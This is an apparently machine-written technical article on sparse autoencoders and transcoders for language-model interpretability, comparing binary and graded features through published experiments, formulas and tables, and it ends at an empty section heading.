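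One possible reason is that a feature's direction is slightly off. Suppose it is tilted by 10 degrees from the direction for Arabic towards the direction for an unrelated concept. Arabic text of strength 5 then gives an activation of 4.9, while the unrelated concept at the same strength gives 0.9. Faint traces of Arabic could also give 0.9, so the weak activations would come from both concepts even though the strong ones come only from Arabic.

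Some apparent errors come from the test. The automatic test for a DNA feature accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and it often disagreed with the feature at low activations. When Bricken and colleagues checked a sample of these disagreements, the feature was right in all but two. For example, the test rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. By contrast, a feature for Hebrew did respond weakly to other languages.

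These results support ignoring the weakest activations, as JumpReLU's threshold does. They are much weaker evidence for making all the remaining activations equal, because a feature's name can fit activations of both 6 and 12 even if the two have different effects on the rest of the network.

### Rounding features after training

If strength mattered little, we could round the features of an existing SAE to 0 or 1 without losing much. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, using published SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. For each text, they added up each feature's activations over all tokens, then replaced the total with 1 if it was above 1 and with 0 otherwise. A simple classifier used these 0s and 1s to detect toxic messages, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and other categories.

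The rounded features did about as well as the best graded version, which used only the 50 strongest features on each token. Rounding could lower the scores when the researchers had already discarded the weaker features. Wider SAEs gave lower scores, and the drop was steepest without rounding.

This shows that on/off features can be enough for sorting texts, which is easier than reproducing what a model computes. Summing a feature's activations across tokens also mixes strength with repetition. A feature with an activation of 0.3 on four tokens totals 1.2 and counts as on, while one with an activation of 0.9 on a single token counts as off. The classifier receives at least 16,000 features at once, so the related features that are on can partly indicate how strong a property is.

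Gallifant and colleagues report that rounded features often beat the model's own activations, though sometimes by tiny margins. SAE features from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.794 in toxicity detection across several languages, compared with 0.792 for the model's activations. Peng and colleagues describe a larger evaluation with 113 classification tasks, in which SAE features gave no advantage. They note that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the activations it reconstructs.

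### How many bits is strength worth?

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending a model's activations to someone else, and prefer the SAE that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy. If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the message for one token needs at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits. The second term is the cost of specifying which features are active. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000, they assume 7 bits per strength and get 1,405 bits per token. About 950 of these identify the active features and 455 give their strengths. If all strengths were fixed, the same number of bits could identify about 96 active features instead of 65. By this measure, a binary SAE is worthwhile if it can match the graded SAE's accuracy with fewer than 96.

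The 7 bits are an assumption, but Ayonrinde and colleagues did test rounding on SAEs trained on handwritten digits. Storing each active value with about 5 bits, or 32 levels, changed the squared error by about 0.0001, compared with a target error of 0.0150, so very fine differences in strength were unimportant. But the experiment doesn't show how much error would result from reducing the 32 levels to a single "on" value.

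The bit count also penalises extreme sparsity, because a wider SAE needs more bits to identify each active feature. Among SAEs with the same error on the digits, those with many active features learned small fragments and those with very few learned nearly whole digits. SAEs between these extremes gave the shortest description, and their features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

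### Building a network from fixed vectors

Rounding an existing network doesn't give it a chance to adapt. Tamkin and colleagues instead retrained language models so that parts of each layer could output only sums of fixed vectors, called codes. For each token, the method works as follows:

1. Take the output vector of an attention head or an MLP.
2. Compare its direction with every vector in a learned codebook, typically of 10,000 codes.
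3. Choose the $k$ codes with the most similar directions.
4. Replace the output with the sum of those codes.

Each code is either added to the sum at full size or left out, so its strength can't vary. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, plus a penalty that keeps the chosen codes close to the vector they replace. Choosing codes is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through, so the researchers use a straight-through estimator.

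The table shows the share of next tokens that models predicted correctly on Wikipedia text. Every model except the last has 410 million parameters, not counting the codebooks.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.5% |
| 8 codes per attention head | 46.7% |
| 64 codes per attention head | 48.4% |
| 100 codes per MLP | 42.5% |
| MLP output split into 16 parts, 64 codes each | 48.5% |
| Ordinary, 160 million parameters | 46.8% |

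Using eight codes per attention head lowered accuracy about as much as switching to a model less than half the size. On simple children's stories, accuracy fell less, from 59.3% to 57.9%. Retraining the network was essential. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the Wikipedia model and trained only the codes, accuracy was 31.2%.

We can't tell how much of the loss comes from fixing the strengths, because the codebook also limits how many vectors a head can combine. No model in the comparison uses the same number of codes with adjustable strengths.

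Fixed strengths make a model easier to steer, because researchers don't have to search for the right amount of a feature to add. Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active on most of a text about one topic, then switched them on while the model wrote. The share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when they replaced one of the eight codes in each chosen head, and to 95% when they replaced all eight. For films, the share rose from 27.5% to 42.5% and then 90%. These figures come from word lists (the football list includes "league" and "trophy"), so they measure whether the topic came up, not whether the text made sense. One steered passage, for example, began with a war and turned into a review of a video game.

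A more controlled test used number sequences generated by a machine with 100 states. Each MLP layer had only 128 neurons, but the codes identified individual states with an average precision of 97.1%, against 70.5% for the best neurons. Replacing one state's codes with those of a second state made the model predict what should follow the second state. But using a single code per component greatly reduced the share of valid moves the model generated, to 64% from 97% for the ordinary model.

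Tamkin and colleagues also worry that codes can't express degrees of a property such as sentiment. They suggest a network could use several codes together or give each degree its own code.

### When direction carries the value

Some quantities don't fit on a single scale from weak to strong. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE features with similar directions and looked at what each group reconstructs together. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found that some groups arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and others do the same for months.

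A single SAE unit gives a misleading picture of such a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a ReLU unit's direction points at Monday. Its activation is the cosine of the angle between Monday and the day in question, or zero if the cosine is negative:

| Day | Saturday | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | 0 |

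Someone who names the unit from its strongest examples would call it "Monday" and might dismiss its weaker responses to Sunday and Tuesday as noise, but those responses correctly reflect how close the days are. Rounding the activations at a threshold of 0.8 would make the unit detect only Monday, while rounding at zero would make it detect "Sunday, Monday or Tuesday". Either version would be easy to name but would lose the information about the distances between days.

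The strength of the unit's response is also ambiguous. In the groups that Engels and colleagues found, the distance from the centre of the circle also varies, and they describe this distance as intensity. A Tuesday at twice the usual intensity would give the unit in the table an activation of 1.25, more than a Monday at the usual intensity.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 of 49. They then moved the model's position on the circle to another day and set the rest of the layer's activity to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as effectively as replacing all of the layer's activations with those for the other day. Tests with positions inside and outside the circle suggest that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

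This is good evidence that the model uses the circle, but weaker evidence that the circle has to be continuous. The days mostly sit at seven separate points, so seven on/off units could represent them. To look for values in between, Engels and colleagues used phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The first moved towards Sunday and the second towards Tuesday, as expected if the scale is continuous. But this test doesn't show whether the model uses these small shifts. The researchers also found few other groups they could interpret, and don't know whether their method or the models explain this.

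Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, separate presence from value explicitly. They write a model's activation vector as

$$\Psi(x)=\sum_{f}\rho_f(x)\,\mathbf{v}_f(x),$$

where the sum runs over the features present in the input $x$. The number $\rho_f$ measures the presence of feature $f$, and $\mathbf{v}_f$, a vector of length 1, gives its value. An "atomic" feature, such as one for the Eiffel Tower, always has the same direction, so only its presence can vary. For a feature such as colour, the direction changes with the hue.

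When GPT-2's representations of the years 1900 to 1999 are all scaled to length 1, they lie along a winding curve, and their order on the curve matches the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. The year can therefore be recovered without knowing the overall strength of the response. But an SAE represents points between two of its directions by mixing them in different proportions. If both units can only be on or off, the only intermediate point they can represent is the one with both on. Making units binary can therefore lose a value even when the feature's overall strength doesn't matter.

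### Representing brightness with on/off units

Suppose a network has to represent a brightness between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 1/16. One graded unit can do this directly. There are also at least three ways to do it with binary units:

- Eight threshold units switch on at 1/16, 3/16 and so on up to 15/16, and each adds 1/8 to the reconstruction.
- Three binary digits add 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to a constant of 1/16.
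- Eight band units each cover one eighth of the range, and the active one supplies the midpoint of its band.

The table shows how each represents a brightness of 0.7. The last column applies Ayonrinde and colleagues' measure, which adds up the entropy of each unit separately, assuming all brightness levels are equally common.

| Code | Units | Activations at 0.7 | Reconstruction | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
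| Graded, rounded to eight levels | 1 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | 3 |
| Thresholds | 8 | First six on | 0.75 | 5.8 |
| Binary digits | 3 | On, off, on | 0.6875 | 3 |
| Bands | 8 | Only the sixth on | 0.6875 | 4.3 |

The graded unit has the simplest name, "brightness", though a full description must also include that its activation rises in proportion to brightness. Each threshold unit has a clear condition, such as "brighter than 5/16", but half of them are on for an average input. A test would need examples that fall between neighbouring units' thresholds to tell those units apart.

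The first binary digit means "brighter than one half". The third is on in four bands, from 1/8 to 1/4, 3/8 to 1/2, 5/8 to 3/4, and 7/8 to 1. Someone looking at the images that turn it on would find dark and bright ones with no obvious connection, although the unit follows an exact rule. Its meaning is clear only when we read it with the other two digits. The digits need fewer bits than the other binary codes, so the shortest description isn't always the easiest to interpret.

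The band units combine clear names with rare firing, because each is on for only an eighth of inputs. They are also harder for a network to compute. If brightness $b$ lies along a straight line in the network's activations, a unit that applies a threshold to a weighted sum can switch only once as $b$ increases. To be on only between 5/8 and 3/4, it has to switch twice. A weighted sum can do this if the network also represents $b^2$, since

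$$-b^2+\tfrac{11}{8}b-\tfrac{15}{32}$$

is positive only in that band. Representing both $b$ and $b^2$ turns the straight line into a curve. Modell and colleagues suggest that this is why language models bend their representations of simple quantities into extra dimensions, since it lets the next layer compute more functions with weighted sums alone. The third binary digit switches seven times, so it would need powers up to $b^7$.

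## Do binary features in language models get better names?

Tamkin and colleagues had no graded version of their codebook models to compare with. In September 2025, Quirke and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders in two versions, one with graded activations and one with activations restricted to 0 or 1, and had a language model name the features of both.

On average, binary features got better names than graded ones. But in the smaller of the two language models, this advantage disappeared or reversed when features were weighted by how often they fired. Some binary features fired on more than half of all tokens, and such features tended to have poor names.

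### Removing the strengths from a top-k coder

The binary top-k coder adds one step to an ordinary top-k SAE or transcoder. After the selection, it replaces every remaining positive value with 1:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{Binarise}\big[\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}})\big]+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

If $k$ is 3 and the largest pre-activations are 7.1, 2.4 and 0.3, a graded coder passes those three numbers to the decoder, while a binary coder passes 1, 1 and 1. A binary feature therefore adds the same vector to the decoder's output every time it fires.

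Most of the experiments use skip-transcoders, which add a linear term, $W_{\mathrm{skip}}\mathbf{x}$, to the output. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) proposed this design in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. The linear term isn't binary, so even a binary skip-transcoder can pass graded information from input to output without using its features.

Quirke and colleagues trained through the 0/1 step using a straight-through estimator with the slope of a sigmoid. A temperature of 2, which flattens the sigmoid, made training more stable. At a pre-activation of 6, the slope of $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z/2)$ is about nine times that of an ordinary sigmoid, so strongly active features still receive a useful gradient.

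They also tried Gumbel-softmax, which could make training unstable when combined with the top-k rule. They therefore replaced top-k with a rule they call GroupMax, which divides the features into $k$ equal groups and keeps the largest pre-activation in each. Training with GroupMax was reliable and improved reconstruction, but two features in the same group can never fire on the same token, even if both apply.

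The two language models were SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, which have 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues trained most coders on 10 billion tokens. For the smaller model, they trained each coder three times from different random starting points, with $k$ ranging from 16 to 128.

Training binary SAEs with Adam, a standard optimiser, left nearly all of their features unused. Quirke and colleagues used a version of Signum instead. Signum uses only the sign of each weight's averaged gradient, so a weight with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. This could help unused features recover, although they didn't test that explanation.

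The change of optimiser complicates the SAE comparison, because the graded SAEs for the smaller model were trained with Adam. Both kinds of skip-transcoder for that model were trained with Adam, so comparing them is a cleaner test of what binarisation does.

### Better names for the average feature

Quirke and colleagues recorded each feature's activations over 10 million tokens, then sampled 100 features from each of four layers. The language model Llama 3.1 named each sampled feature based on 40 passages that activated it. It then used the name to classify 50 new activating passages and 50 random passages that did not activate the feature. The researchers calculated F1 scores for both detection and fuzzing.

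In fuzzing tests on the smaller model, binary skip-transcoders matched or beat graded ones in every layer and at every value of $k$.

One feature in a graded skip-transcoder illustrates the problem that binarisation was meant to solve. In the top 70% of its activation range, the feature fires inside docstrings, the passages in Python programs that explain what the code does. In the bottom 30%, it also fires in many texts unrelated to code. The name Llama generated for it refers to special characters and symbols with various purposes and doesn't mention docstrings.

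The test takes passages from the whole activation range. If they are spread evenly, even a perfect description of the docstring firings would miss 15 of the 50 activating passages, giving a recall of 0.7 and an F1 score of at most 0.82.

A graded feature can add a little of its direction to an unrelated passage if that slightly improves the reconstruction, but a binary feature must add all of it or nothing. Adding all of it would often make the reconstruction worse, so training should tend to keep the binary feature off in such passages. This could explain why the names improved on average.

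Binarisation also made the coders less accurate. When Quirke and colleagues replaced part of the language model with a coder, the model's next-token predictions got worse, and more so if the coder was binary. Binary coders also explained less of the variance in the activations they were trained to predict.

### Features that fire on more than half of all tokens

In layer 9 of the smaller model, the binary skip-transcoder's most frequent feature fired on over half of all tokens, while no feature of the graded skip-transcoder fired on more than 10%.

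Quirke and colleagues show examples from one of these very frequent features, which fires throughout passages about weight loss, a cyclone forecast and the visitor centre at the US Capitol. They found no interpretable pattern. When they weighted the scores by firing rate, binary skip-transcoders often did worse than graded ones.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks*, recommend this weighting because a plain average can hide poor names on features that fire often. In the median SAE studied in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the most active 3.3% of features accounted for half of the total activation. Smith and colleagues found that names tended to get worse as firing rates rose in graded SAEs too, so frequent, badly named features aren't unique to binary coders.

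A weighted score can be unreliable when it comes from only 100 features per layer. If one feature fires on half of all tokens and the other 99 each fire on one token in 1,000, the first receives 83% of the weight, and the layer's score depends mostly on that one feature's name.

The sample can also miss such features entirely. If ten features in a layer of 30,000 fire this often, a random sample of 100 has about a 3% chance of including any of them. The results for the smaller model cover several layers, values of $k$ and training runs, which averages out some of this noise.

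### The opposite result in a larger model

In SmolLM2-1.7B, binary features had better names even after weighting. The transcoders had 64 times as many features as input dimensions, with $k=32$. The table gives F1 scores averaged over four layers.

| Test | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by firing rate | 0.801 | 0.658 |
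| Detection, weighted by firing rate | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Weighting lowered both binary scores, as it had in the smaller model, but they stayed ahead. If this result holds up, the disadvantage of binary features may be limited to small models or particular training settings.

However, the table comes from a single training run of each transcoder, and the sample may have missed the most frequent binary features. The graded scores are also surprisingly low. Three of the four are within 0.01 of 0.667, the F1 score of a judge that always answers "active" in a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages (precision 0.5, recall 1).

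These scores don't prove that the names were useless, because a judge that makes few false claims but misses many firings can have the same F1 score. The graded transcoder may also have trained badly, which would make the binary one look better by comparison. Both used Signum in this experiment, which may suit binary coders better. The graded detection score is identical with and without weighting, which could be a coincidence or a mistake in the table.

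### Recognising concepts from a few features

Binary features did better on sparse probing, a test that doesn't involve names. It measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a labelled concept using only a few features. The table gives scores for skip-transcoders on the smaller model, averaged over three training runs. Higher scores are better. Fine-tuning means extra training so that inserting the transcoder changes the language model's predictions less.

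| Layer | Graded | Binary | Binary with GroupMax | Graded, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| Average | 67.3 | 69.0 | 70.7 | 67.6 | 69.5 |

In the paper's table, the top-k binary version scored higher than the graded coders in three of the four layers, both before and after fine-tuning, and about five points lower in layer 0. GroupMax removed that deficit and had the highest average. The paper's text describes binary coders as worse than graded ones before fine-tuning and better afterwards, but the table doesn't support the claim that they were worse before. Some of the differences are uncertain, with standard errors of up to 3.5 points.

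Knowing which features are on may be enough for a classifier, as with Gallifant and colleagues' rounded features. This could explain why the probing scores are good even though the next-token predictions are worse.

*On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) supports this explanation in a different setting, networks with a wide layer in which only $k$ units are active. Recording only which units were active, and not their activation values, lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points at every width, with a median drop close to zero. Binarising an ordinary ReLU layer lowered accuracy by a median of about 0.4 points at the largest widths.

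### A perfect score for an imperfect name

Quirke and colleagues also examined a binary feature whose name had perfect detection and fuzzing scores. The name describes the verb "search" and its variants, often in the context of looking for something. The feature does fire on words such as "search", "searching", "looking" and "quest".

But it stays off for some of these words. In a list of book titles, for example, it fires on one occurrence of "Search" and not on another. The name is therefore too broad, and predictions of the feature's behaviour based on it would sometimes be wrong.

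The test was unlikely to reveal this error. Detection works on whole passages, so a "search" that the feature skips doesn't count against the name if the feature fires on another "search" in the same passage. The 50 non-activating passages were random, so few if any would have contained a skipped word, as with the "stop" feature.

Quirke and colleagues suggest that negative examples with similar meanings might have exposed the problem. Their scores may therefore overestimate how well the names work for both graded and binary features.

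The top-k rule may explain why the feature skips some words, because the feature stays off whenever enough other features have higher pre-activations, even if its own is high. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses paraphrased text to study this kind of unreliability in graded top-k SAEs. Another possibility is absorption, in which a more specific feature, perhaps one for book titles, activates in place of the general one. Quirke and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

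### Do badly named features matter?

If the badly named features had little effect on the language model, researchers could ignore them. To test this, Quirke and colleagues ranked all the features of one binary transcoder in layer 9 by fuzzing score and divided them into groups that fired about the same number of times in total. They then switched off one group at a time and measured how much the language model's predictions got worse.

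Nearly all the groups had about the same effect. The exceptions were two groups with very high scores, which mattered more than the rest.

The groups had equal numbers of firings, so a badly named feature mattered about as much per firing as most well-named ones. A feature that fires on half of all tokens can therefore have a large total effect, and ignoring it would leave out a substantial part of what the transcoder does. The experiment covers only one layer of the smaller model, so the pattern may differ in other layers or models.

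### Did the polysemanticity just move?

Quirke and colleagues propose that information once stored in weak activations moved into the very frequent features. On this view, binarisation removed one source of polysemanticity, but polysemanticity returned in another form. They suspect that it is "ineliminable", though they acknowledge they can't prove this.

If they are right, no method could fully decompose a network's activations into interpretable features. They compare this possibility with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view that the mind is irreducibly holistic and not built from logical atoms.

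Binary coders have no weak activations and, at least in the smaller model, have more features that fire very often. These frequent features may carry the information that weak activations carry in a graded coder, but the evidence doesn't establish this. One test would be whether the frequent features predict when a graded coder's features are weakly active. Some of the information must have been lost rather than moved to other features, because the binary coders reconstructed less of the original activations.

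A feature without a clear name may also have a function that its input examples don't show. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies graded SAE features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others raise or lower the probability of words that begin with a particular letter. One of these fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.

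Many of the frequent features in that study form pairs with nearly opposite directions. Each pair represents one quantity that can be positive or negative, so either feature could be active on a large share of tokens without combining unrelated concepts.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether frequent features come from the language model or from SAE training. They removed the directions of frequent features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned far fewer frequent features than the original SAE. Removing the directions of the same number of rarer features didn't have this effect. The language model itself therefore seems to contain information that is relevant to a large share of tokens.

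Another finding by Sun and colleagues fits Quirke and colleagues' view better. Some frequent features appear to stand for different things in different texts. One pair of features seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one member of such a pair, the model tended to write about the topic linked to that feature in the same text. They then used a language model to judge which member of the pair each continuation matched. Its judgement was uncertain in 2–5% of cases when it was given examples from the same text, but in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. Features like these may have no single meaning across all texts, although they could also represent something general that is hard to put into words.

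Neither result explains why the graded skip-transcoder in layer 9 had no features above 10%. Both versions were trained on the same language model, so the difference must come from binarisation or from how the binary version was trained.

### Other explanations for the frequent features

Frequent features may help a binary coder represent amounts, which it can do only by combining features. An on/off feature carries the most information when it is on half of the time. In the brightness example, the third binary digit looked meaningless alone, although it followed an exact rule. If the frequent features work similarly, they result from forcing graded quantities into a binary code, and a different coder might not need them.

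Fixing the number of active features could add to the problem. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed an SAE only five active units, every unit mixed several features, especially the units for frequent features. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct features and the same limit, so training to reduce reconstruction error favoured the wrong features.

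A binary coder probably needs a larger $k$ than a graded one, because it may need several features to represent one strength. If so, comparing the two at the same $k$ puts the binary coder at a disadvantage. But Quirke and colleagues tried values of $k$ up to 128, and binary features in the smaller model often still had lower weighted scores. A low $k$ could fully explain these scores only if even 128 was too low.

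The coders may also have had too few features. A wider binary coder could use separate, rarer features for different strengths, like the units that each covered one band of brightness. Quirke and colleagues warn that the best width might take too much compute to train. An extremely wide coder would also defeat the purpose, because it could have a separate feature for every input.

Some of the coders had many dead features, which reduce the effective width. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that fixing this might change their results. With 32 features active per token, 30,000 live features have an average firing rate of 0.1%. If only 3,000 are live, the average is 1%. Dead features could therefore make the remaining ones fire more often, but this doesn't explain why a few fire on more than half of all tokens.

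The training didn't directly discourage such features, because the top-k rule doesn't limit how often each one fires. A penalty on high firing rates could discourage them. Quirke and colleagues mention that Smith and colleagues tried one and didn't find it particularly promising. Smith and colleagues' own account is more favourable. They report that their penalty largely eliminated frequent features in graded SAEs and made reconstruction only slightly worse. But they were unsure whether it had only split each frequent feature into several rarer ones that were just as hard to interpret.

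Later work also suggests that a set of binary units doesn't have to include very frequent ones. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) trained binary features with an entropy penalty over each batch, and they lack the long tail of frequent features that its ordinary SAEs have. Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, compressed a language model's representations of 127,600 news articles into 16 binary units. A penalty pushed each unit towards being on for 37.5% of articles, and the actual rates ranged from 33.7% to 39.6%. These units are far from rare, and they describe whole articles instead of tokens, so the result doesn't replicate Quirke and colleagues' experiment. No independent replication appears to have been published by late 2026.

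Quirke and colleagues don't recommend binary coders for most purposes. They suggest trying coders that mix binary and graded features, because some concepts are naturally on or off while others come in degrees. The mixture could be fixed before training, but they would prefer to let the data determine it. Gao and colleagues' three-valued unit for list nesting is one that might stay graded.

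## Can an entropy penalty make binary features rare as well?

The binary top-k coder of Quirke and colleagues fixes how many features are active on each token but doesn't control how often each one fires. Cho, Yang and colleagues posted *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Their autoencoder also outputs only 0s and 1s, but it can switch on any number of units for a token. An entropy penalty, calculated over a batch of tokens, encourages each unit to be predictable. Most units appear to fire rarely, but the penalty can't fully explain this, because a unit that is almost always on is just as predictable as one that is almost always off.

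### The step function and the two penalties

The input $\mathbf{h}$ is a hidden state, the vector that one layer of a language model passes to the next. The autoencoder turns it into a code $\mathbf{a}$ of 0s and 1s, then rebuilds it:

$$\mathbf{a}=\mathrm{step}(\mathbf{h}W_{\mathrm{in}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{a}W_{\mathrm{out}}+\mathbf{b}.$$

The step function outputs 0 for negative numbers and 1 otherwise. In the backward pass, Cho and colleagues use a straight-through estimator with the slope of a sigmoid. For a batch of $n$ hidden states, training minimises

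$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\left\|\mathbf{h}^{(m)}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(m)}\right\|_2+\alpha_e\sum_i H(p_i)+\alpha_c\sum_{i\neq j}\left|\mathrm{cov}(a_i,a_j)\right|,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the batch on which unit $i$ is on and $H(p_i)$ is its entropy. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The default value of both $\alpha_e$ and $\alpha_c$ is $10^{-7}$, and the entropy penalty stays off for the first quarter of training. Late in training, the reconstruction loss is roughly 0.001 to 0.01, so even a total entropy of 1,000 bits adds only 0.0001.

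The covariance penalty discourages units from firing together. If all units were independent, the sum of their entropies would equal the entropy of the whole code. Two on/off units with zero covariance are independent, but three or more units can be dependent even when every pair has zero covariance. Suppose two units are each on half the time, independently, and a third is on when exactly one of them is. Every pair is independent, yet the third unit adds no information because the first two determine it. The penalty is also weak for rare units. Two identical units have a covariance of 0.25 if they are on half the time, but about 0.001 if they are on for one token in 1,000.

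The encoder has no bias, so doubling a hidden state never changes its code. This conflicts with Cho and colleagues' suggestion that their autoencoder can separate features that share a direction and differ only in distance. Training also can't make a unit rarely active by lowering its bias, because there is no bias to lower. But hidden states in language models tend to share a large common component, which the weights can use in place of a bias.

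### Why the penalty needs a batch

A unit's firing rate can't be computed from a single 0 or 1. An L1 penalty on a binary code counts the active units on each input, so every firing adds the same amount to the penalty, whether the unit fires rarely or often. The total penalty depends on the number of firings, not on how they are divided among units.

How much a firing changes the entropy penalty depends on how often the unit fires on the rest of the batch. The penalty's slope with respect to a unit's firing rate $p$ is $\log_2((1-p)/p)$, which is 6.6 at a rate of 1%, 3.2 at 10%, zero at 50% and negative above 50%. The penalty therefore pushes units below 50% towards off and units above 50% towards on. It pushes a unit's output equally for every input in the batch, but inputs near the threshold affect the weights most because the sigmoid is steepest there.

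The push is strongest on units that already fire rarely. Two units that each fire on 10% of inputs have a combined entropy of 0.94 bits. If one fires on 20% of inputs and the other never fires, the total falls to 0.72 bits, although the number of firings is the same. For a given amount of activity, the penalty is therefore lower when firing rates are unequal, which could encourage some units to fire often and others to die.

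The penalty is also the same whether a unit is rarely on or rarely off. Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights swaps its 0s and 1s. Reversing the signs of its outgoing weights and adjusting the bias $\mathbf{b}$ then restores the original reconstruction. A unit that was on 10% of the time is now on 90% of the time, but all three terms of the loss are unchanged. If most units end up rarely on, that must be partly because of where training starts and which solutions it reaches most easily.

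A batch also gives only a rough estimate of how often a rare unit fires. With the default batch of 512 hidden states, a unit that fires on one input in 1,000 doesn't fire in about 60% of batches.

### A missing term in the printed formula

The entropy of an on/off unit is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Cho and colleagues' formula includes only the first term, $-p\log_2 p$, and their appendix refers back to this formula without adding the second.

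| Firing rate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full entropy | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Printed formula | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The two versions nearly agree for rare units. But the printed version peaks at a rate of about 37%, so it would push a unit that is on 40% of the time towards always on, while the full version would push it towards off. The printed version also penalises a unit that is on 90% of the time less than one that is on 10% of the time. Since training can swap a unit's 0s and 1s without affecting reconstruction, the printed penalty would favour units that are on most of the time.

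A test on artificial data suggests that the researchers used the full formula. They chose $r$ perpendicular directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions and made each example by summing a random subset, including each direction independently with probability 1/2. The data therefore have an entropy of $r$ bits. For values of $r$ from 0 to 512, the trained autoencoder's estimates closely matched $r$ at different hidden widths. A perfect code with one unit per direction would score $r$ under the full formula but only $r/2$ under the printed one. A code with two units per direction could also score $r$ under the printed formula, but the covariance penalty discourages such duplicates.

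When Cho and colleagues switched off both penalties, the estimates were clearly higher, so the penalties helped training find a more compact code. But the correct code in this test has each unit on half of the time, so the test provides no evidence that the method finds rare features.

They also estimated the entropy of hidden states in the language model Llama 3.2-1B. The entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, at a higher value in deeper layers. They interpret this as a limit on how much context each layer can hold. For a sentiment task, adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the entropy at the last token, which they take as a sign that examples help the model discard irrelevant information. Both interpretations depend on how well the autoencoder's code represents the hidden states. Its reconstruction isn't perfect, and its units may not be fully independent.

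### Turning 0s and 1s into a ranking

To name a unit, Cho and colleagues wanted to know which units mattered most on each token. Binary activations can't be ranked by strength, so they calculate what they call burstiness, which compares a unit's output with its average:

$$\beta_i=\log_2|a_i-\bar a_i|.$$

The highest possible value is 0. Here are three examples:

| Average activation | Burstiness when on | Burstiness when off |
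|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −6.64 |
| 0.40 | −0.74 | −1.32 |
| 0.90 | −3.32 | −0.15 |

Burstiness measures how surprising an output is, and the paper proves that a more surprising output carries more information. Burstiness doesn't indicate how strongly a concept is present, because a unit gets the same score every time it fires. As the last row shows, a unit that is usually on scores highest when it switches off, so its "activating" examples could be the tokens on which it outputs 0.

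The naming procedure, ComSem (short for "common semantics"), has three steps:

1. For each of 8,192 tokens from a collection of books, list the ten units with the highest burstiness. For ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs), use activation strength.
2. For each unit that appears in enough lists, show a language model five of its tokens in their sentences and ask what they have in common.
3. Ask the model whether this name fits up to eight other tokens from the unit's lists.

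The score is the share of "yes" answers. For instance, a unit named "body part nouns" scored 1, and its examples included "head", "arms" and "eyes".

ComSem doesn't require a language model to predict numerical activations, which language models may do badly. It instructs the language model to give the most specific name that fits, but it never tests a name on tokens outside the unit's lists, so it can't detect names that are too broad.

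Using the top ten also filters out many frequent units. A unit that is on for 40% of tokens appears on a list only when fewer than ten other units are in a more surprising state. Even if the autoencoder had many such units, they might barely affect the average score.

### More features, but lower average scores

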